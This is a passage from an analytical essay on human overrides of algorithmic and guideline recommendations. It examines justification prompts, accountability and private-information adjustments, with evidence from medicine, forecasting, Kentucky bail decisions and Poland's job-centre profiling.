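All these medical prompts enforce guidelines. A guideline against antibiotics for colds is right in almost every case it covers, and the designers had already excluded many of the exceptions. When a model disagrees with a skilled person, it can be right far less often. In the trauma radiography example, the AI was right in only 53% of disagreements.

Suppose that having to write a reason stops people from making half of their departures, whether right or wrong. If 95% of the departures are wrong, then for every 200 that people would have made, the request prevents 95 mistakes and 5 good decisions. If only 53% are wrong, it prevents 53 mistakes and 47 good decisions. People change their minds equally often in both cases, so a dashboard of override rates would look the same, even though the second case has almost none of the benefit of the first.

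The social pressure may not transfer either. A doctor who prescribes antibiotics for a cold breaks a professional standard that colleagues share, which is why an empty justification in the chart is embarrassing. Nobody has a professional duty to agree with a model, so a similar sentence about a rejected prediction might embarrass no one, and the prompt would then have less effect. Alternatively, management might treat the model's output as a standard, which would pressure people to conform to something that is often wrong. Copying the wording of the PSA alert would be particularly misleading, because a designer can't honestly call a decision unnecessary when the model only estimates that it probably is.

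The effects of extra work and a visible record should carry over from guidelines to algorithms' predictions, since neither depends on where the recommendation came from. Goodwin's experiment supports this for extra work, because it used statistical forecasts rather than guidelines. Excluding known exceptions also carries over. If people keep giving the same good reason, the system can often detect that situation and stop asking for a reason.

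### Why a request can work without anyone thinking again

In their 2013 trial plan, Persell and colleagues explain why they expected accountable justification to work. It tells doctors what they ought to do, and it exposes their decision to colleagues. It also makes following the guideline the default, because only departing from it requires any action. They list four reasons why people tend to stay with a default:

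- They take it as a recommendation.
- It is less effort.
- They compare the alternatives with it, and the disadvantages of leaving it weigh more heavily than the advantages.
- They expect to regret a bad result more if they chose it actively than if they let it happen.

A doctor can respond in any of these ways without looking at the patient again. Regret is a particular problem for good departures. Suppose a doctor suspects that the model has underestimated a patient's risk. If she overrides it and is wrong, she has signed an explanation for her decision, whereas if she follows it and the patient gets worse, she did what the system recommended. Asking for a reason makes the first error more uncomfortable than the second, even if they are equally likely and the second is more harmful.

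### Accountability for the process and for the outcome

How much the requirement to give a reason matters depends on what people expect to be judged on. Reviewers may judge whether a decision turned out well (outcome accountability) or whether the person made it sensibly, given what was known at the time (process accountability).

Judging a departure by its outcome can conflict with judging it by the reason given, even when the reviewers are competent. Suppose a hospital considers a missed resistant infection ten times as bad as an unnecessary broad antibiotic. A broad drug is then worth giving whenever the risk of a resistant infection is above 1 in 11, or about 9%. The model predicts a 5% risk for one patient, but the doctor knows of a positive test at another hospital that raises it to 30%, so she is right to override the prediction. A reviewer who reads her reason would approve every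 such override, but one who looks only at outcomes will count it as a mistake in the 70% of cases where the laboratory finds no resistant infection. A few outcome-only reviews could teach her to stop making good departures.

Process accountability therefore seems the better fit for a reason request, but it works only if reviewers can tell a good reason from one that is merely well worded. Fildes and Goodwin found that forecasters readily explained every movement in a sales graph, including random ones. In an example they retell from financial news, the price of US Treasury bonds rose after the capture of Saddam Hussein in December 2003 and fell half an hour later, and Bloomberg News explained both movements by the capture. Someone who can explain random movements this easily will have no trouble supplying a reason when asked, and may become more confident after doing so.

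The reasons people state can also leave out their real ones. Armstrong and Collopy (1998), in *Integration of Statistical Methods and Judgment for Time Series Forecasting*, cite a survey of forecasters at 96 US corporations, whose main reasons for changing statistical forecasts were knowledge of the environment (39%), knowledge of the product (30%) and past experience (26%). But in a separate survey of 45 managers at a large conglomerate, 64% believed that forecasts were often politically motivated. Few people would admit in writing that they raised a forecast to please their boss, and they could cite product knowledge instead.

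Skitka, Mosier and Burdick found in *Accountability and Automation Bias* (2000) that people made fewer errors from relying too heavily on an automated aid when they were accountable for their overall performance or the accuracy of their decisions. This accountability gave them a reason to check the aid as well as themselves. Most requests for a reason, however, apply only to people who disagree with the algorithm. Someone who accepts a wrong recommendation has nothing to explain, so the request gives them no reason to check it.

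Accountable justification also tells people which answer their reviewers would prefer. Doctors who don't know what a colleague will think have to consider a case from several sides to be safe, but once they have read that antibiotics are not indicated, they can avoid criticism by cancelling the order. Following the prompt in this way is good enough when the guideline is nearly always right. A designer who wants people to use their own knowledge should describe the model's estimate without implying that disagreement is a fault, and make sure reviewers sometimes praise a well-reasoned override.

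### When giving reasons makes judgment worse

Having to explain a judgment can also make it worse. In *Thinking Too Much* (1991), Wilson and Schooler asked students to rate strawberry jams. Students who first analysed why they liked or disliked each jam agreed less with expert tasters than did students who simply rated the jams. Wilson and Schooler explain that analysing reasons can draw attention to the wrong features.

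Asking for a reason may lead people to drop departures they cannot put into words. A hotline worker may have heard something in a caller's voice that suggests a child is in danger. If the worker can only explain it as "the caller sounded odd", they may decide that this is not good enough to write down and accept the low score. Another worker may confidently override the score for a weak reason that is easy to state, such as a previous complaint that the model has already counted. Departures would then depend more on how easily people can state their reasons than on whether those reasons predict anything. Judging jam is very different from making a professional prediction, so this is a risk to look for, not an established effect of these prompts.

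The content of the request may matter too. People who have already chosen an answer tend to look for evidence that supports it, which makes them overconfident. Asking "Why are you departing from the model?" encourages this. Thinking of a reason against the chosen answer has done better at bringing confidence in line with accuracy. Armstrong, Green and Graefe (2014), in *Golden Rule of Forecasting*, advise asking forecasters to write down reasons both for and against their forecasts, and report that this reduced error by 8% on average. That figure comes from only two comparisons, neither of which is specifically about overriding a model. Still, a box for "What might the model have right here?" is easy to try, and it prompts a second look more directly than a demand for justification does.

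### Forms of the request

Accountable justification is technically optional, because the order goes through even if the box is empty, but the sentence inserted in the record discourages people from leaving it empty. The abdominal and skin versions of INSPIRE required an answer. A requirement guarantees an entry but not a useful one, and hospital logs are full of meaningless text. When people can skip the box, those who do write something probably mean it.

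Requiring a reason doesn't guarantee a change in behaviour either. *The effectiveness of behavioral economics-informed interventions on physician behavioral change* (Wang and Groene, 2020) describes a trial with 96 primary-care doctors, some of whom received a list of patients eligible for a statin, a drug that lowers cholesterol, and had to choose whether to prescribe it and give a justification. Their prescribing rose by 4.1 percentage points compared with usual care (interval −0.8 to 13.1). Among doctors who also saw how they compared with their peers, it rose by 5.8 points (interval 0.9 to 13.5). Only the second result is statistically distinguishable from zero, but the intervals overlap too much to show that the peer comparison made the difference. Unlike the other trials, this one aimed to get doctors to start a treatment rather than stop one.

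The outpatient antibiotic prompt accepted only free text, while INSPIRE offered four specific reasons and "other". A menu is quicker to use and easier to count. It also shows people which reasons the organisation accepts, which can reassure someone who has a good reason and give an excuse to someone who doesn't. Free text takes longer, so it deters more departures, and it can capture reasons the designers didn't think of. The forecasters' answers in Armstrong and Collopy show how a menu can fail, because an option like "past experience" would fit almost any departure, good or bad. Someone can check a reason like "a positive test at an outside hospital". In either format, people should find it harder to invent a checkable fact than a general justification.

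The outpatient prompt relied on the possibility that colleagues would read the reasons, although the trials did not test a private version. Peer comparison shows that publicity isn't essential. The researchers emailed each clinician individually to say how they compared with the best performers, and colleagues did not see the results. Debra Goff, an antibiotic specialist quoted by CIDRAP, attributed the lasting effect of peer comparison to competition and said that "public shaming works", although the comparisons were not public. When a model is often wrong, private feedback on how a person's overrides turned out can also show them that their overrides are good, which a public demand for justification does not do.

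Many organisations collect reasons that no one sees in a useful form. In a survey of 149 forecasters, mostly in the US, 69% of companies claimed to record the reasons for their adjustments. Fildes and Goodwin observed four companies and found that none did so effectively. They recommend recording a reason for every adjustment, as a first step towards reducing changes in the wrong direction, and then reviewing large errors without assigning blame. The purpose is to help forecasters learn from their reasons later, whether or not writing them down changes the forecast that day.

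The accountable justification prompt appeared after the doctor ordered the drug, when the easiest response is to defend the order. The list of suggested alternatives appeared earlier, as soon as the doctor entered the diagnosis. In the Chicago pilot, the list reduced the odds of prescribing across all respiratory infections by 28%, while accountable justification had no clear effect. In the larger trial, only accountable justification clearly reduced prescribing compared with the control group. The two prompts differ in content as well as timing, so neither result shows which timing is better.

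The distinction also becomes less clear over time, because doctors who expect to be asked for a reason can respond before they order anything. A conscientious doctor may think the reason through first, while a hurried one may avoid the question.

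## Asking for the information the model lacks

The outpatient antibiotic prompt told doctors to write their reason for prescribing. A prompt can ask a narrower question, such as "What information do you have that the model lacks?" Suppose a doctor orders the broad antibiotic for an elderly patient who was in hospital last month. If the prompt asks why, she can truthfully write "elderly, recent admission". But if the model already uses age and past admissions, that answer should not change its estimate. The narrower question makes her think about what else she knows, such as a positive test at another hospital.

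She can also answer "nothing". That would be embarrassing as a justification, but it is useful here because it shows that she and the model drew different conclusions from the same facts. Grove and Meehl distrusted this kind of departure most.

The form also needs a separate option for people who accept the model's prediction but object to its recommendation. Without it, they would have to invent a fact that the model lacked or follow the recommendation even when departing from it would suit the patient better.

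### Why people use private information badly

People do not naturally keep what only they know apart from everything else. Balakrishnan, Ferreira and Tong (2026), in *Human-Algorithm Collaboration with Private Information*, propose that people tend to average their own prediction with the algorithm's:

$$\text{final prediction} = w \times \text{own prediction} + (1-w) \times \text{algorithm's prediction}$$

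The weight *w* stays about the same from case to case, whether or not the person has valuable private information. Balakrishnan and colleagues call this naive advice weighting.

Suppose a shop manager gives equal weight to her own sales forecast and the model's. In one week she has no extra information, and in another she knows about a local festival that isn't in the model's data.

| | Ordinary week | Festival week |
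|---|---|---|
| **Model's forecast** | 100 | 100 |
| **Manager's own guess** | 120 | 150 |
| **Average of the two** | 110 | 125 |
| **Best forecast** | 100 | 160 |

In the ordinary week, she should have left the model's forecast alone. In the festival week, she adjusted it in the right direction but by 35 units too little. She did the same thing both times, but someone might diagnose algorithm aversion from her ordinary weeks alone or overreliance from her festival weeks alone.

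Her guess of 150 is the sum of 90 for normal sales, which was 10 too low, and 60 for the festival, which was right. The model is better at forecasting normal sales, and only she knows about the festival, so the best forecast adds her 60 to the model's 100. Averaging the two forecasts would include half of her mistake about normal sales and only half of the festival's effect.

No constant weight solves this problem. If she gives her own forecast a weight of *w*, she is wrong by 20*w* units in an ordinary week and by 60 − 50*w* in a festival week. If fewer than two weeks in seven have a festival, she minimizes her average error by ignoring her own forecast, but is then wrong by 60 units in every festival week. If festivals are more common than that, she does best by ignoring the model, but is then 20 units too high in every ordinary week.

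A prompt that only makes departures uncomfortable would reduce *w*. If *w* fell from a half to a quarter, her error would shrink from 10 to 5 in the ordinary week but grow from 35 to 47.5 in the festival week, because the prompt discourages the useful part of her adjustment as much as the useless part.

Researchers who combine forecasts from several people face the same difficulty. *Combining Information from Multiple Forecasters* (2017) explains that any weight on a person's forecast applies both to their private information and to the information they have in common with others. Palley and Satopää (2023) add that a simple average overweights the shared information.

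Balakrishnan and colleagues tested their theory in an online experiment in which people predicted demand for 20 products and could see an algorithm's predictions. Participants' private information was valuable in some cases but not in others. They did tend to give the algorithm's predictions a constant weight, following them too closely when they knew something useful and not closely enough when they didn't. This increased their prediction error by 20% to 61%.

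People do notice the quality of outside information, though. *Algorithmic Transparency in Forecasting Support Systems* (2024) reviews an experiment in which forecasters received temperature data that were sometimes highly and sometimes only mildly predictive. They responded to the difference and also used a statistical forecast. In a 1998 experiment from the same review, business students received rumours about the direction of a series of figures. They used correct rumours well and quickly recognised incorrect ones, although an incorrect rumour made them discount new information for a while. In both experiments, the researchers supplied the extra information as a separate item. The shop manager has to separate the festival from her general impression of sales herself, which may be the harder part.

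### Telling people which variables the model uses

People need to know what information a model uses before they can say what it lacks. In their second experiment, Balakrishnan and colleagues therefore told participants which variables the algorithm takes into account, which they call feature transparency. Participants could not see how the algorithm used those variables, but their prediction error still fell by 25%, because they were better at judging when to move away from the algorithm and by how much.

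A third experiment aimed to replace averaging altogether by encouraging participants to start from the algorithm's prediction and move away from it only on the basis of their private information. The shop manager would then add 60 in the festival week and nothing in the ordinary week. Error fell by 34%. The 25% and 34% come from separate experiments, so their difference is only a rough guide to how much the extra instruction adds. Both results support asking the narrower question, because these participants improved by becoming more selective about when to depart from the prediction.

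A list of variables gives the manager different information from a description of the model's training data. If she learns that the model was trained on three years of sales from 200 shops, she has a better idea of how far to trust it in general, which may help her decide how much weight to give its prediction. She still can't tell whether the prediction accounts for this week's festival. Training data matter more when the whole case is unlike those in the training data, for example when her shop has just opened in a country where the company had never traded.

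Explaining the model in more detail may not help. Hofman, Wallach and colleagues (2018) ran experiments with 3,800 people who saw models that made identical predictions but differed in how many variables they used and whether their workings were visible. People who saw the workings of a model with few variables were better at anticipating its predictions. But they were no better at following it when they should, and seeing the workings made people worse at catching a model's large mistakes. Listing a few variables may therefore be more useful than showing the formula.

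The list can also mislead, because a model can capture a fact that is not on it. If the festival falls in the same week every year and the model uses last year's sales, its forecast may already include some of the extra demand, and adding 60 would count that demand twice. A doctor might find that "frailty" is missing from a model's list, even though age, past admissions and laboratory results together carry most of the same information. The prompt can reduce this risk by describing what the variables cover, such as "includes events that happened in the same week last year".

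### Asking for an adjustment instead of a forecast

The manager's answer is more useful if it includes a number. A company could ask for her full forecast and let an algorithm combine it with other data, or it could ask how much the model's forecast should change to account for what only she knows. In *Eliciting Human Judgment for Prediction Algorithms*, Ibrahim, Kim and Tong call the second answer a private information adjustment and prove that it leads to more accurate predictions than the full forecast when people's judgments contain random error.

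A simplified version of the argument starts with a model that reads the shared facts correctly. Let *V* be the true effect of the manager's private information, *e* her random error in reading the shared facts, and *u* her random error in judging the private ones. Then

$$\text{her forecast} - \text{model's forecast} = V + e + u$$

$$\text{her adjustment} = V + u$$

Asking for the adjustment removes *e*, because she no longer has to estimate anything that the model can estimate for itself.

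Suppose *V* and *e* each have a typical size (standard deviation) of 20 units and *u* has a typical size of 10. If the company ignores the manager, the typical prediction error is 20. The error falls to 14.9 if the company gives her full forecast the best possible weight, and to 8.9 if it does the same with her adjustment. The adjustment has a smaller advantage when she is also bad at judging her private information. If *u* has a typical size of 20, the error is 16.3 with her full forecast and 14.1 with her adjustment.

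These numbers match the pattern Ibrahim and colleagues derive, in which the advantage of asking for an adjustment grows as people become less consistent about the shared facts and shrinks as they become less consistent about the private ones. For someone perfectly consistent, the two questions work equally well. Controlled experiments with students and online workers supported these predictions.

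This seems to conflict with Goodwin's experiment, where entering an adjustment helped less than having to request a change or give a reason. But giving people a box for adjustments is not the same as asking them for private information. In the ordinary week, a manager whose own guess is 120 can type "add 20", which is just her full forecast in another form. Ibrahim and colleagues asked for the effect of information that the algorithm did not use, and they assumed that an algorithm would take the answer as an input and could give it less than full weight. The wording of the request and the weight given to the answer probably matter more than whether people type a total or a difference.

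A company should rarely apply these adjustments in full. In the first numerical example, the best weight on the manager's adjustment is 80%, even though she is right on average, because some of each adjustment is noise. Real forecasters may also adjust too much. *Overconfidence in Private Information Explains Biases in Professional Forecasts*, by Adam, Kuang and Xie, uses economic forecasts from the Survey of Professional Forecasters to separate the part of each revision that public information could explain from the rest. It finds that forecasters overreacted to the information behind the rest for almost all variables and time horizons.

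The manager did the opposite in the festival week. She used too little of her private information, perhaps because she was averaging her guess with a model's forecast, which made her adjustment smaller. A prompt that tells people to stop averaging could remove that restraint and leave any exaggeration in the final forecast. To correct for this, the company can compare past adjustments with what happened. If managers have typically added 60 for a festival and sales have typically risen by 40, the company can apply two-thirds of the next adjustment.

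Asking for a number also helps when people know something they can't put into words. According to *Introduction to the Special Issue on the Human-Algorithm Connection*, Flicker (2025) developed a method that corrects managers' forecasts for bias and turns them into estimates of how likely each level of demand is. An algorithm can then use these estimates to calculate how much to order. In eight experiments, some of which used images or sounds as the private information, people didn't have to explain what they had noticed, and the method worked better than either letting them place the orders themselves or using an algorithm without their input.

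### Showing selected facts

A prompt can also help people see what information the model lacks by showing them some of the facts behind its prediction. In *Algorithmic Feature Highlighting for Human–AI Decision-Making*, Guo and Spiess (2026) study systems that show a person a few selected facts about a case instead of a prediction. For the antibiotic order, the window might show "no resistant bacteria on record in this hospital" in place of a 5% risk. A doctor who knows of a positive test elsewhere would immediately see that the model lacks that result.

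How well this works depends on how readers interpret the selection of facts. Guo and Spiess call readers sophisticated if they also learn from which facts were chosen, such as by inferring that the system would have shown a recent operation if there had been one. Naive readers take the displayed facts at face value and fill in the rest from general experience. Selections designed for sophisticated readers can mislead naive readers badly, and the best such selections can be impractical to compute. Guo and Spiess therefore recommend designing for naive readers.

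More facts do not always help such readers. Suppose a machine has fault A, fault B or neither, each with probability one-third. A technician who learns that fault A is absent raises the probability of fault B from one-third to one-half. If the machine has neither fault, learning this true fact has made the technician's overall picture of the machine less accurate.

Guo and Spiess illustrated the theory with data on 1,521 homes in the Minneapolis–St. Paul area and a simulated naive reader who had to work out each home's characteristics and value. They scored the reader's errors on a scale where showing nothing gives 1 and lower is better. Choosing up to ten facts separately for each home gave 0.160, which was better than showing all 43 available facts (0.236) or the same ten facts for every home (0.385). However, the algorithm could use each home's recorded value to choose which facts to show.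 A system predicting a future event would not know the outcome, so a real prompt would probably gain less.

People's private information complicates the design because the designer usually doesn't know what they know. Guo and Spiess prove that extra information can't increase a sophisticated reader's expected error, so the best selection for someone with no private information also gives the best protection against the worst case. That selection may still waste space on facts the person already has. The proof does not cover naive readers, for whom the simpler selections are meant. Highlighting is a promising way to word a prompt, but it has not yet been tested with real staff.

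### Using the answers to improve the model

Once people have said what the model lacks, someone has to find out whether they were right.

1. Sort the answers into a small number of codes before looking at any outcomes. Two people should code a sample separately, and if they often disagree, the codes are too vague.
2. For each code, count how often the override proved right. Also compare the outcomes with those of similar cases in which nobody overrode the model.
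3. If a reason predicts the outcome, record the underlying fact for every case and add it to the model.
4. If overrides with a particular reason are wrong less often than the break-even rule requires, stop flagging them.
5. Repeat the check on new cases, and again whenever the model changes.

The codes should distinguish between facts outside the model's data, facts the model already uses, and objections to the recommendation. They also need a place for signs that the model has gone wrong, such as the faulty scores on the child-welfare hotline. *Introduction to the Special Issue on the Human-Algorithm Connection* summarises a field experiment on loan applications in which Wang and colleagues (2025) found that people and an algorithm together did better than either alone. The gains were significantly larger when evaluators used inconsistencies in the algorithm's output as grounds for overriding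 it. An evaluator who spots an inconsistency has a good reason to depart from the prediction, even without knowing anything extra about the applicant.

Testing a vague reason is safer than rejecting it in advance. Liu and colleagues (2023) found that ride-sharing drivers were less likely to follow a recommendation about where to go if it conflicted with their own experience of that place and time. "My experience" could mean years of local knowledge or the memory of two lucky evenings, and only the results of many such overrides can show which is more common.

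Suppose a model predicts that 300 deliveries will arrive on time, and planners override it, saying the deliveries will be late. Among similar deliveries where the planners did not override the model, 14% arrive late.

| Planner's reason | Overrides | Arrived late, so override was right |
|---|---|---|
| **A driver has reported a closed road** | 60 | 57 (95%) |
| **The customer's site has restricted hours** | 50 | 30 (60%) |
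| **This carrier is often late** | 120 | 42 (35%) |
| **No outside information** | 70 | 14 (20%) |

If a flag leads people to reverse 40% of wrong decisions and 10% of right ones, as assumed earlier, flagging is worthwhile when more than 20% of the decisions are wrong. Only 5% of the closed-road overrides are wrong, and even allowing for chance, the true rate is probably below 14%. Flagging all 60 would, on average, correct about one wrong decision and reverse about six right ones, so the company should stop flagging them.

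Overrides that cite the carrier's record need a different response. They are wrong 65% of the time, so the flag should stay. But those deliveries arrive late two and a half times as often as similar ones, so the model should include the carrier's record, as well as the site's restricted hours. When planners have no outside information, their deliveries arrive late only slightly more often than similar ones, 14% of which are late, and the difference could be due to chance.

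With 20 codes in the table, one or two may look impressive by luck, so the company should check any promising code against later deliveries. The log also contains only the overrides that planners kept after seeing the flag. If less certain planners dropped their overrides because of the flag, the 95% may be higher than it would be without one, so the company should check the figure again after removing the flag.

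To add a reason such as a closed road to the model, the company needs information about closures for every delivery, perhaps from a traffic service. Planners reported closed roads only when they disagreed with the model, so the log doesn't record closures on other routes. Training a model on it could mix the effect of a closure with the effect of a planner being worried enough to object. Information for every delivery would also let the system check for a closed road before showing a flag. If only the planner can know about the closure, a single click on "closed road" could end the prompt without further explanation.

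Free-text answers take longer to sort, but language models may help. Guo and Spiess cite work from 2026 in which researchers fine-tuned a language model to extract from a supervisor's knowledge signals that complement an existing recommendation. An organisation could use a similar method to search thousands of typed reasons for facts that its codes don't cover, and test those facts against outcomes in the same way.

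In medicine, contextual information about patients is a plausible candidate for a new input. *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues, 2023) found that professional radiologists performed better on average when they received contextual information that the AI did not have, but not when they received the AI's predictions. If such context keeps appearing among the reasons for good overrides, it is worth trying to record it in a form the model can read.

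### What organisations have done

Published cases document parts of this procedure, but it is hard to find one in which an organisation coded people's reasons, tested them and added them to the model. At Alibaba's warehouses, the researchers learned from the overrides themselves without asking workers to explain them. Another case in *Introduction to the Special Issue on the Human-Algorithm Connection* comes closer to a continuing exchange. Te'eni and colleagues (2025) built a system called Fusion to classify messages in online forums about drug trafficking and hacking. People and the model gave each other feedback over eight rounds, and both improved at the task. The feedback concerned how to classify messages, not why people overrode a recommendation.

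The best evidence from business comes from a large field experiment by Kesavan and colleagues (2025) at a US chain selling car parts. Staff could adjust the forecasts that an inventory algorithm used to manage stock, and profits rose by 4.92% on average. In the earlier experiment at a car-parts retailer, merchants overrode a tool's decisions directly, and profitability fell by 5.8%. Nobody designed the two experiments as a comparison, so the difference may have other causes. But it fits the idea that a person who knows about a festival should tell the system about the extra demand and let it work out the order.

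The gains were largest for products with high profit margins, little sales history or large suppliers, so a retailer could begin by asking for private information about those. Kesavan and colleagues also found that forecast accuracy alone was a poor measure of the adjustments' value, because the company's goal was profit. A retailer testing which reasons to keep should therefore measure how much money each kind of override makes or loses, as well as how often it is right.

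## Asking only those who depart, or everyone

Most of the prompts described so far appear only when people disagree with the model. Anyone who accepts its answer can move on to the next case. This changes how sure people have to be before they depart from the model's answer, even if the prompt contains no new information.

### How sure a person has to be

Suppose a person faces a yes-or-no decision in which either kind of error causes the same loss, *L*. Let *P* be the person's estimate of the chance that the model is wrong. Departing is an error if the model is right, so its expected loss is (1 − *P*)*L*. The expected loss from adhering is *PL*. With no prompt, the person does best to depart whenever *P* is above one-half.

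Now suppose that departing requires a written reason, which costs *k* in time and trouble. (This *k* and the *d* below are not the ones in the earlier formulas for choosing flags.) The person departs only if

$$(1-P)L + k < PL, \quad \text{that is, if} \quad P > \frac{1}{2} + \frac{k}{2L}$$

Suppose an error is as bad as losing ten minutes. If the reason takes one minute to write, the threshold for departing rises from 50% to 55%. If it takes five minutes, the threshold rises to 75%. If it takes ten, even someone who is certain that the model is wrong gains nothing by departing.

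Blame has a slightly different effect. Suppose the reason costs nothing to write, but an error made while departing carries an extra penalty, *d*, because the override is on record. The person then departs only if

$$(1-P)(L+d) < PL, \quad \text{that is, if} \quad P > \frac{L+d}{2L+d}$$

When the penalty is as bad as the error, the confidence threshold for departing is two-thirds. It never reaches 100%, however large the penalty, because someone who is certain of being right expects no blame. That person would still have to fill out a long form, so the form can stop departures that fear of blame would not.

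Excusing people who follow the model has the same effect as blaming people who depart from it. If following the model spares a person half the penalty for an error, the threshold is again two-thirds. An organisation that never punishes departures from the model can still discourage them by forgiving every mistake people make by following it.

### When a higher threshold helps

Suppose people think the model has a 60% chance of being wrong in each of 100 cases, and a 90% chance in each of another 100. A threshold of two-thirds stops them from departing in the 60% cases but not the 90% ones. Whether this helps depends on how often the model is actually wrong in the 60% cases.

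| | Model wrong in the 60% cases | Errors if people depart | Errors if people adhere | Effect of the prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Beliefs well calibrated** | 60 | 40 | 60 | 20 more errors |
| **People overrate themselves by 20 points** | 40 | 60 | 40 | 20 fewer errors |

Asking only those who depart for a justification can correct for overconfidence, but only if the form takes the right amount of time. People who overrate their judgment by 10 percentage points should depart only when they feel at least 60% sure they are right. The formula gives that threshold when *k* is a fifth of *L*, so the form should take two minutes if an error is as bad as losing ten minutes. A longer form would make them too reluctant to depart.

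For well-calibrated people, any such demand makes decisions worse, but a small one does little harm because it mainly stops departures that were only slightly more likely to be right than wrong. Abandoning a departure adds an average of 0.1 errors when *P* is 55% and 0.5 errors when *P* is 75%. If people's beliefs are spread evenly, doubling *k* quadruples the loss from abandoned departures. Unless a designer has evidence that people are overconfident, a short question is much safer than a long one.

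The same demand for justification applies to everyone, however good their judgment. A threshold high enough to restrain most of the judges in the bail study would also prevent some of the better judges' good overrides.

### Recommendations that act as defaults

People can face a penalty for departing from a recommendation even if no rule imposes one. *Algorithmic Assistance with Recommendation-Dependent Preferences* (McLaughlin and Spiess, 2022) presents a mathematical model in which people treat a recommendation as a default and feel worse about an error if it came from departing from that default. One institutional reason is that a doctor who harms a patient after ignoring an algorithm may expect more scrutiny than one who followed it. Similarly, a manager can more easily defend a bad hire if the test favoured the applicant.

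Another reason is that, as with other defaults, people give the disadvantages of leaving a recommendation more weight than the advantages. If they give the disadvantages λ times as much weight, their threshold for departing becomes λ/(λ + 1). Someone who gives them twice as much weight needs to be two-thirds sure before departing, even when nobody has asked for a reason or threatened a penalty. Asking for a reason then raises a threshold that may already be too high.

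McLaughlin and Spiess prove that stronger penalties increase adherence and, if the designer and the user agree on how bad each error is, make decisions worse or leave them no better. Their leading example shows how. The person sees one number between 0 and 1, the machine sees another, and the outcome is bad if the two add up to at least 1. The machine tells the person only whether its number is above one-half. With equally serious errors, the example gives these error rates:

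| | Error rate |
|---|---|
| **Person alone, or machine alone** | 25% |
| **Person with the recommendation, no penalty** | 12.5% |
| **Penalty for a wrong departure equal to the error itself** | 13.9% |
| **Penalty so large that nobody departs** | 25% |

The moderate penalty loses little of the benefit of combining the two sources of information, while the extreme one loses all of it. In other settings, the result can be worse than giving no recommendation when the machine has much less information than the person but the person is afraid to contradict it.

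The thresholds also depend on which error is more serious. In the earlier example, where a missed resistant infection was ten times as bad as an unnecessary broad drug, the doctor's threshold was 9% and her patient's risk was 30%. If the blame for an unnecessary override feels as bad as the unnecessary drug itself, her threshold rises to 17%, and she still overrides. If the blame feels four times as bad as the drug, her threshold rises to 33%, and she gives the standard drug.

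McLaughlin and Spiess suggest giving a recommendation less often if people are particularly afraid to override it, and showing "don't know" when the algorithm's prediction is uncertain. Where people see a risk score that implies a recommendation, the system can withhold middling scores. This loses information, but it leaves people free to use their own judgment when the score is least informative. They acknowledge an exception to their main result: if users care about the wrong things to begin with, pressure to adhere may improve decisions even though it keeps users from acting on some of what they know.

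### How a recommendation gave judges cover

Evidence from Kentucky suggests real decision-makers respond to blame in this way. Albright (2025) studied about 131,000 bail decisions from 2011 to 2013 in *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*. A court officer described each case to a judge by telephone within 24 hours of the defendant's arrival at the jail, and the judge decided in a few minutes whether the defendant would have to post money to be released. The officer could also tell the judge whether a checklist rated the defendant's risk as low, moderate or high.

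In June 2011, a new law began recommending "lenient bail", meaning no money bail, for every defendant at low or moderate risk. The law did not change how risk levels were calculated, so judges who already heard them learned nothing new about any defendant. If recommendations work only by informing people, the law should not have changed those judges' decisions.

Before the law, judges set lenient bail for 31% of low- and moderate-risk defendants. That share rose by 15 percentage points relative to high-risk defendants, for whom the law recommended nothing. The law also required judges to consider the risk level, which had been optional, and this could explain part of the rise. Albright estimates that judges were already using the risk level in about 80% of cases. After accounting for the remaining cases, she finds that the recommendation increased lenient decisions by 30% to 40% for defendants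 near the high-risk cutoff. Lenient bail also rose by about 15 points for people charged with misdemeanours who had no risk factors, whom judges could have recognised as low-risk without an algorithm.

Albright argues that the recommendation protected judges from blame. If a defendant commits a crime after being released, the judge can point out that the legislature recommended release. Judges in New York City routinely told their courts that they were releasing people only because the law forced them to. Jailing someone by mistake is much less visible, because a defendant in jail cannot show that release would have been safe. Selective labels therefore distort blame as well as data, and without the recommendation, judges risked more blame for being lenient than for being harsh.

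The Kentucky result shows that pressure to follow a recommendation does not always make people more cautious. It made judges more lenient, because the recommendation favoured the choice they would otherwise have been blamed for. Whether their decisions improved depends on how many of the additional defendants they released missed court or committed crimes, and on how much harm jail would have done to the others.

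The law also required judges to give a reason for overriding the recommendation, but a few words to the officer, such as "flight risk", were enough. Albright's estimate includes any deterrent effect of this requirement. That effect cannot have been overwhelming, because judges still set money bail for roughly half of the defendants for whom the law recommended against it.

Albright also describes a study by Hausman (2024) of US Immigration and Customs Enforcement, where release rates halved after the agency removed release recommendations from its risk tool. The tool's predictions changed at the same time, so removing the recommendations may not explain the whole fall.

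### Typed justifications in Poland's job centres

The system that Poland's job centres adopted in 2014 came with a much stronger demand for reasons. Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska, in *Changing social citizenship through information technology*, describe how it scored 24 items about each unemployed person and assigned them one of three profiles. The profile determined which kinds of help the person could apply for. About a third of people fell into the third profile, and the centres had nothing to offer most of them.

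Counsellors could change a profile, but they had to type a justification, and an on-screen message reminded them that the system recorded every change. They changed only 0.58% of profiles. They evidently knew how to do it, since 49.3% of counsellors had used the option at least once.

AlgorithmWatch's *Poland* attributes the rarity of overrides mostly to lack of time, and also to fear of repercussions from supervisors if someone later questioned the decision. These causes correspond to *k* and *d* in the formulas. The low rate does not mean that staff thought the profiles were right. *Poland* cites a government evaluation in which 44% of local job centres called profiling useless in their daily work and 80% wanted the system changed.

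In 2015, 69% of profiling interviews took four minutes or less, so a justification that took two minutes to type would have made a typical interview at least 50% longer. Changing a profile also exposed a counsellor to more blame than leaving a wrong one alone, because the change left a record that the ministry could inspect, while an uncorrected profile mainly hurt the unemployed person, who had no right to appeal. If the system assigned the wrong profile to even one person in twenty, official overrides could have corrected at most 12% of its mistakes.

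Counsellors still used their judgment, but earlier, when they entered the answers. The list of obstacles to finding work did not include homelessness, so some counsellors chose "too much competition" or "health restrictions" instead. Others made sure that a homeless person ended up in the third profile regardless of the automatic score. These choices left no justification to review, and the override log showed almost perfect agreement with the algorithm even though counsellors were influencing its results.

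Kentucky and Poland can be set beside Allegheny County's child-welfare hotline and its "mandatory" label.

| | What an override required | How often people overrode |
|---|---|---|
| **Kentucky judges** | A few words by telephone | Roughly half of lenient recommendations |
| **Allegheny County hotline staff** | A supervisor's approval | 34% of mandatory labels |
| **Polish job counsellors** | A typed justification on a monitored record | 0.58% of profiles |

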